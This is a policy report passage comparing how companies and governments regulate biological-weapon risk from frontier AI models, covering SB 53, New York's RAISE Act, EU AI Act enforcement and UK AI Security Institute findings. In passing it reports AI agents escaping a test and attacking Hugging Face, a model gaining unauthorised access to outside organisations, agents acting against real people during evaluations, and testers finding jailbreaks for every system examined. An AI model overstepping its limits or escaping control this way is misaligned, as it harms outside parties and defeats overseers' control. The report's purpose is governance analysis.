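| Anthropic | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The model replaces the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | Filters, access controls and monitoring at least as strong as the present ones, covering more uses at the higher threshold |
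| OpenAI | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without a person | No release unless OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to risk "significant but not severe" harm | The model helps the same people enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale | No general release unless Google judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a written safety case at the higher threshold |

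The companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its model with the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as public tools improve. But when Google DeepMind decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that a rival has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

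None of the three documents gives a test score for its thresholds. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. Relying on judgment is defensible because benchmarks go out of date quickly, but it means the developer decides whether its own model has reached a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomed several changes but criticised the company's reliance on internal judgment.

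Under these frameworks, a company can usually still release a model that crosses a threshold if the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections against weapons misuse as a precaution, according to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025). It also released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although its June 2026 warning about them closely matched the wording of its lower threshold.

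### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. If those measures were not ready, the company would have had to stop, whatever its competitors did. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a version that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

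Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about some of its own measures. But a promise that depends on competitors' behaviour gives the least protection when competition is fiercest, which is when a company is most tempted to weaken its safeguards.

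Anthropic still promises to delay development or release, if necessary, when it has a clear lead or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their ability to automate AI research, so a model that crossed only a biological threshold would trigger neither. The company plans to keep its existing biological protections regardless of what others do, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

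Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. The version of 26 May revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it judged to be below that threshold. The revision may have been an improvement, but the policy's changelog does not show whether the models would also have been below the threshold under the old wording. Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to change the threshold.

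### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the law covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. The law places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

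All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model by the day they release it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

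SB 53 addresses biological weapons in its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model, by giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. The definition is in effect a test of uplift, but it names no method for measuring uplift.

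Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report, misleads the public or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers also have duties under the act, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

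Under SB 53, California can enforce only the framework a company adopts to comply with the law, which may not be its best-known one. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and EU rules, and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so dropping that policy's commitment to pause did not by itself change the compliance framework. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is broader because it covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk.

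A developer can also weaken the framework that binds it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change. A company can therefore abandon its commitments as long as it publishes its reasons, although Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argued that the law would keep companies from doing so "quietly".

### New York's RAISE Act

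Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

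New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the text of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 and substitutes one that follows California's law almost word for word. The earlier text, which many summaries still describe, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new list of developers' duties contains no such ban. The final law also leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

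| Element | SB 53, in force | RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed or operated in New York |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The same |
| Test | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework |
| Who verifies | The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports but has no inspectors under the act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services reviews reports and can make rules |
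| Who pays | No fee | Large developers, through assessments |
| Breach | Up to $1 million per violation, in a suit by the Attorney General | Suits by the Attorney General, and daily fines for missing or false disclosures |

New York is stricter than California in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, counted from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle each risk. California lets a large developer choose any reasonable schedule for sending the state its assessments of models used inside the company, but in New York the new office must agree to the schedule.

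The office could matter more than any of these differences, because it will have its own income and can write rules. PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* reports that a large developer will have to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of oversight costs to develop, deploy or run a frontier model in the state. The office will be able to fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. When Hochul signed the original bill, her office announced maximum penalties for more serious violations of $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. But the disclosure statement covers matters such as ownership and contacts, and filing it does not require passing a safety test.

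### If a developer crosses its own threshold and releases the model

A large developer does not automatically violate SB 53 by releasing a new model that its testers conclude has crossed the company's lower biological threshold. If the company's safety framework calls for certain filters at that threshold and the developer has installed them, it has complied.

If a developer's framework promises filters and they are missing, the developer has broken its own framework and can be fined. A violation is harder to prove when the framework depends on the company's judgment. OpenAI's framework rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The state would probably need internal records showing that the company had judged the risk too high or had never made the assessment it described.

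The developer commits a separate violation if its published report omits the required summary of the test results or falsely claims that the model stayed below the threshold. A false claim may be easier to prove than inadequate safeguards, because a court can compare the published report with the internal one. The act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

Executives might try to avoid the problem by rewriting the framework just before the release. SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a material change, so the public might not see the new version until weeks after the model goes on sale. The Attorney General could argue that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, but the act does not settle this.

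The developer would not have to report the crossing as a critical safety incident. That term covers injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. It does not cover a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused, so developers generally have to report biological misuse only after someone has been harmed.

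Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, though members of the public can report incidents. Employees who assess or manage these risks may be the state's best source of evidence. The act forbids developers from retaliating against them for reporting a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The act does not define how to count violations, and its penalty clause does not provide for a court order to withdraw the model.

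### Enforcement so far

No fines under SB 53 appear to have become public in the law's first eleven months. Outsiders cannot yet tell how much developers have reported, because individual incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of them until 1 January 2027.

California's largest case against a frontier developer concerns hacking. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which about 700 of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking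 spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

The reported claims rest on older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, rather than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so one company would have to commit 400 violations to reach $1 million. But the state can also use it to seek court orders to stop a practice, along with any profits the company made from it. Because the law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, the Attorney General might be able to treat a company's violation of its safety framework as one and ask a court to restrict the model. No court has yet decided whether that would work for a biological risk.

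The case also shows how the state can get evidence without inspectors. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before suing. It could also subpoena a company it suspected of ignoring its own biological threshold, but it would first need a reason to investigate.

### Federal pre-emption

President Trump wants to replace state AI laws with a single "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in its way. The order aims to avoid "50 discordant" sets of state rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department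 might challenge the law. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act so far.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Congress has passed no general AI statute, but the department could argue that the state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce or force companies to speak. New York limited its law to models developed or operated in the state, which MultiState thinks may help it survive such a challenge.

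Congress could override both laws. The framework for federal legislation that the White House published in March 2026 contains no biological safeguards. If Congress displaced the state laws on those terms, developers would no longer have to follow their own biological thresholds, and no federal duty would replace the state one.

New York copied California's threshold, definitions and most of its duties, so developers have less reason to complain about inconsistent laws here than with many other AI laws. OpenAI already uses one document for both California and the EU, which suggests that a large developer can manage overlapping disclosure rules. A developer that sells nationwide still has good reason to want one set of rules. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and only for the functions that regime covers.

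Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient" when several companies have already said their models pose greater biological risks.

Under both state laws, the state office may let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict. The early-warning system that the Super Intelligence Force is planning could qualify if the federal government publishes standards for it that match the states' own.

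## The European Union

Like California, the European Union lets developers write much of their own safety plan, but its AI Act also lets a regulator test the model itself and order it off the market. The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

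### What the AI Act requires of a developer

The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, including harm to public health and safety. It presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing needs in advance, so the notice will often be due before training has finished. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

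Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (red-teaming), and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Act mentions biological weapons in a recital rather than in Article 55. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read an EU law, and this one lists lower barriers to making such weapons among the systemic risks. A developer could not tell from the Act alone which biological tests to run or what result would be too dangerous.

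### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of this detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers can rely on its Safety and Security chapter to comply with the systemic-risk duties, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

That chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For CBRN, the developer must ask whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or significantly increases the damage they could do. The definition therefore covers both beginners who need explanations and experts who want a more harmful weapon, and it also covers accidents.

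| Duty | In the AI Act | In the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art methods, with documented adversarial testing | Tests that reflect the skill of likely attackers; outside evaluators in most cases |
| Risk assessment | Assess possible systemic risks and their sources | Measurable risk tiers, chosen by the developer, including at least one the model has not reached |
| Mitigation | Mitigate those risks | No release unless the developer finds the risk acceptable |
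| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | A first report within 10 days for a death, or 15 for serious harm to health |
| Security | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure | Protection against insiders and non-state attackers, at least |

Before releasing a model, signatories must also send the EU AI Office a report explaining why they consider its risk acceptable. These reports are more useful to a regulator than the public summaries California requires, because they can include details that would be dangerous to publish. But the AI Office does not approve the reports, and signatories can release a model without waiting for a reply.

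The Code treats 20 working days as a sign that evaluators have had enough time for most tests. Those four weeks are reasonable for benchmarks and red-teaming, but participants in Active Site's trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory. In practice, therefore, the Code does not require a trial of that kind before each release.

The Code's main weakness is that it does not specify where the tiers should be, so two signatories could test for the same biological risk, get the same result and reach opposite decisions about release.

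Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Microsoft also signed, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out, and the first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties. Article 55 requires them to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's and explain any gaps, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. A company that preferred its own biological tests would therefore have to show that those tests were adequate. Signing does not prove compliance, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under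 the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office enforces these rules on the Commission's behalf. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report on the start of enforcement, sets out the main powers by article:

- **Article 91** lets it demand documents and information from a developer.
- **Article 92** lets it evaluate a model and obtain the access it needs. Lawfare notes that this can include source code, and that the office can commission independent experts.
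- **Article 93** lets it order a developer to take corrective measures, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- **Article 101** provides for fines.

The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. Before then, developers had duties, but the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

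Under Article 93, the Commission can demand extra safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not set that condition for ordering a model's withdrawal, although the order would have to be proportionate, so the Commission could probably act quickly in an emergency. Unlike the US Commerce Department in June 2026, it would rely on a law written for AI models, with duties the developer could read beforehand.

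The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the calculation is:

0.03 × €10 billion = €300 million

The limit is €300 million because that is higher than the fixed amount of €15 million, which matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. In California, the same developer would face at most $1 million per violation.

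The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing an information request can itself bring a fine. A misleading answer can too. This is important for biological risk because much of the evidence is in unpublished test results, which a developer might otherwise withhold. The AI Office prepares the case, but the Commission decides whether to impose a fine, which the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase.

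The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left the systemic-risk duties and the August enforcement date in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

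The AI Office plans to try technical talks with developers before it turns to penalties. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve. This approach may partly reflect the Office's resources. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July.

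In February the AI Office chose a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, as a contractor to monitor how models might make CBRN threats more accessible. SecureBio (2026), a member of the consortium, is developing the biological tests. The AI Office will then be able to compare a developer's results with its own.

### How the AI Office has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

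The safety questions followed hacking incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She did not mention biology, but all of these matter for biological misuse too.

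In September, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). No fine or order of this kind appears to have become public by early December.

It is also unclear how far these powers reach inside a laboratory. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the hacking incidents. It may not, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. But Article 55 requires developers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

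If the exemption prevails, the AI Office might have no power over a company that used an unreleased model for dangerous biological work without adequate safeguards, and it might not find out. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and anyone can now file a complaint.

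### GovAI's findings on biological risk

The AI Office can demand a developer's biological test results, but it may struggle to interpret them. The research organisation GovAI examined this problem in an October 2026 report, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which finds that the present requirements leave developers considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. GovAI belongs to the consortium working on the AI Office's tests, so it knows the subject well but also has an interest in how the tests develop.

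GovAI's first finding is that regulators cannot easily compare results from different developers, because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Suppose that 10% of beginners can complete a task with a search engine, 15% with last year's models and 20% with a new one. A company that used the search engine as its baseline would report that the new model doubled the success rate, while one that used last year's models would report an increase of a third. Both would be right about the same model, but a regulator who saw only the headline figures would think the first report described a much more dangerous one.

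GovAI recommends that developers report biological uplift in a standard format, which seems easier to achieve than a single compulsory test. A standard format could make differences in baselines obvious, though it would not make different experiments equivalent.

Another gap is trusted-access programmes, through which developers give approved customers access that the public does not have, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need answers that the public version of a model would refuse to give. According to GovAI, evaluations have mostly focused on the standard public release and covered settings like these less consistently. Testing the public version reveals little about what an approved user, or someone who stole that user's account, could do. GovAI wants developers to evaluate these programmes separately.

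GovAI also finds that regulators know little about how developers monitor, escalate and respond to new biological findings, before and after release. The Act's incident-reporting duty does not fill this gap, because an incident generally counts as serious only once harm has occurred. A company that caught a customer trying to get help with a pathogen and closed the account would not necessarily have to tell anyone. GovAI recommends dedicated processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting on biological risk after a model's release.

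Two more of GovAI's five priorities are that developers report how well their safeguards work and withstand deliberate misuse, and that they link each capability threshold to a specific response. Developers would then have to state beforehand what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, which would leave less room for the kind of overall judgment that OpenAI's framework relies on.

Developers could adopt much of this immediately, since GovAI presents its nine recommendations as ways to meet the Code's existing general requirements. Some also depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code. A revision would have some effect even on companies that never signed, because the Commission considers the Code when it assesses their alternatives. But no developer has to follow GovAI's advice, and those with the weakest testing have the least reason to voluntarily adopt a format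 that would reveal that weakness.

### Research, national security and open models

The AI Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public cannot use this exemption just because some of its customers are scientists. The exemption may matter more for biological AI models, since universities build many of them for research alone.

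AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are also exempt, because EU countries remain responsible for their own security. If a defence ministry commissioned a system solely for its own biodefence work, the AI Office would have no authority over it. A developer that also sold the model commercially would still have to meet the Act's requirements for the commercial version.

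Open models get lighter rules only if they have no systemic risk. Developers of these models do not have to prepare the technical documentation that others must keep for regulators and business customers, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. Developers of open models with systemic risk have the same duties as developers of closed ones. The Act is stricter here than the voluntary US framework, which reportedly excludes all open models.

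A recall cannot reach weights that people have already downloaded, so most of the protection has to come before publication. The Code helps by requiring safeguards to be robust against attack, including further training that could remove them, given how the developer plans to release the model.

The Act does much less about the person who removes the safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ additional operations. Removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who makes an open model dangerous this way will usually have no duties under these rules. The original developer has to anticipate what that person might do.

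### The proposed Biotech Act

A biological AI model may fall outside the AI Act, either because it is not general-purpose or because of the research exemption. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act*, proposed in December 2025, would begin to address this. Most of the proposal is about helping the health biotechnology industry grow, but its biosecurity section would require suppliers to check who buys dangerous biological products, including synthetic DNA, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover.

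The bill would set up an Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with up to 25 independent experts appointed by the Commission. Its tasks would include monitoring the capabilities and risks of "AI models in biological applications" throughout their life and helping to write EU guidance for the models' developers.

If the group had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act posed a "biological systemic risk", it would have to issue a "qualified alert" to the Commission and the member states. At least half the members could also issue an alert on their own initiative. The alert would have to identify a contact at the developer and give the facts behind the suspicion.

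For a model covered by the AI Act, the advisory group would instead inform the Act's scientific panel, which could then decide whether to alert the AI Office. This adds a step, but the AI Office could respond with its existing powers, including an evaluation or a recall.

If a model falls outside the AI Act, the Commission and the member states would have to bring the risk under control, but the bill does not specify how. The proposed articles on AI give the advisory group no right to demand a developer's test results or examine a model, and they impose no duty on the developer that a fine could enforce. A government that wanted to stop the release of a dangerous protein-design model would need authority from another law.

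The bill is still stronger than the American proposals that would only commission studies, because an alert would oblige governments to act. The group would also monitor individual models, so it could respond to a new release without waiting for the next report. Its main weakness would be limited evidence, since experts who cannot inspect a model would depend on published research, tips and whatever the developer chose to share. A cautious group might hesitate to issue an alert on that basis.

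The proposal also contains drafting errors. The article on responding to alerts refers to the wrong paragraph, one about dialogue between scientists and industry, and another clause cites the AI Act by the wrong number. Legislators can easily correct them, but the present wording leaves some doubt about which event would trigger governments' duty to act.

The regulation that contains the AI provisions has progressed slowly and is well behind a companion directive, which covers genetically modified microorganisms and the processing of organs. In June 2026, the member states agreed their position on the directive but only opened discussion of the regulation, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European Biotech Directive*. Parliament adopted its position on the directive in late November, and negotiations on a final text were due to begin on 7 December, according to *GM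 microbes* (2026), an account of the vote by the campaign group Save Our Seeds.

The full Parliament does not appear to have voted on the regulation yet. According to EU Reporter, the public health and industry committees share the main responsibility for it. Members have proposed many changes to the committees' draft, and the numbering in one batch, the European Parliament's *Amendments 603*, reaches 857. Once Parliament has settled its position, it will still have to agree on a text with the member states, so the advisory group is unlikely to begin work before 2027.

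## The United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has years of experience testing frontier models for biological capability, but it cannot require a company to provide a model for testing. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but a small team to use them. China regulates biological laboratories and public chatbots strictly, under separate laws that have little overlap. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess their risks, but the fine for failing to do so is small and the government has not yet begun to collect it. Japan relies on companies to cooperate.

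| Element | United Kingdom | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Nobody; developers choose to take part | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Developers of very large models | Businesses, which must cooperate with government policy |
| Trigger | A developer agrees to give access | A service that could influence public opinion | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, plus two further conditions | None |
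| Test | The institute's own tests, with no pass mark | A security assessment, mostly of content | The developer's own risk assessment | None; voluntary guidance |
| Who verifies | AI Security Institute | Cyberspace Administration of China | Ministry of Science and ICT | Nobody, though the government can study incidents |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | The company, for its own assessment | The developer, for its own assessment | Taxpayers, for the safety institute |
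| Breach | No penalty | Warnings, correction orders or suspension of the service | Up to 30 million won for disobeying an order | No penalty |

None of the laws behind this table requires a developer to pass a biological test before releasing a model.

### What the British institute has found

The AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025.

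On the institute's open-ended biology questions, experts with PhDs scored 38% and the best models scored up to about 61%. On questions about failed biology experiments, the experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%. These figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they probably understate what today's models can do.

The institute also asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory plan for a virology task. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The odds ratio exaggerates the difference in success rates a little. If 20% of the internet group had written a workable plan, about 54% of the other group would have done so. That is still a large gain, broadly in line with what Zhang and colleagues found on computer-based tasks.

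The AI Security Institute reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they had a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for these studies and no comparison with people who worked without a model. Persistent people may both use the model more and do better work, so the link between use and success doesn't show that the model helped.

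The institute's testers found a general way around the safeguards of every system they examined. But for biological misuse, this took experts 10 minutes on one leading model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. A novice would need far longer. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended instead on how much work the developer had put into the model's defences, which a law could require.

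In October 2026 the AI Security Institute turned to biological AI models. One of two studies listed in its *Updates on AISI's work* examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked and its effect was selective, but further training could undo it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that the institute co-wrote, had more encouraging results for language models. Models trained on filtered data resisted substantial attempts to teach them the missing biology, though they could still use such information when a user supplied it. Regulators should therefore not assume that a safeguard that works for a chatbot will work for a protein model.

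The other October study tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can do so reliably, restricting access to the original tool protects less than it seems to.

### Access by agreement

The AI Security Institute depends on agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In biology, it assesses models partly against the companies' own risk thresholds, and Britain has set none itself. If the institute judged a model too dangerous to release and the developer disagreed, the institute could warn the company and tell ministers but could not delay the launch.

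One advantage of this arrangement is that a company may show a research partner things it would keep from an inspector. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's testers have found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. Developers can also fix such problems without admitting to a breach.

The weakness became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. A gap that long could easily cover the whole testing period before a launch. The British government could not legally prevent it, and a law binding the developers would have subjected them to conflicting demands from the two governments.

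On 12 October the government announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. A government that demands access to dangerous models must also be able to contain them. During one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and the institute has since tightened the security of its tests.

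### Will Britain legislate?

The British government has not introduced a general AI bill, and ministers have given different signals about whether they want one. In the Cabinet Office's October announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government said it would consider adding AI measures to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, such as reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

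That month the government also tabled a clause to the bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passed such a clause, the government would no longer need a company's permission to test its models. But according to the October announcement, the bill is meant to protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from cyberattacks and from AI systems that escape human control. Officials may not be able to use powers designed for those risks to test whether a chatbot helps people make a biological weapon.

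By December the UK government was playing down the idea of a separate AI law. Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common international safeguards before it introduces dedicated domestic legislation.

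Reynolds has a point, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and could launch in Britain late or not at all. The EU is some evidence against him, since its rules are stricter than anything Britain has proposed and the leading American developers still sell there. But the EU is a much larger market, so companies have more reason to accept its rules.

Parliament has been less patient. In a letter of 4 September, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In November another committee answered that they were not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the British system, and several of them correspond closely to the missing parts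 of an enforceable measure:

- Britain has not defined which harms and risk thresholds are unacceptable, so there is no test.
- Nobody has a statutory power to obtain a model or must independently check a developer's safety claims.
- Developers do not have to report incidents or produce evidence of safety before a release.
- No official can restrict or halt a model's deployment.
- Safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models, are insufficient.

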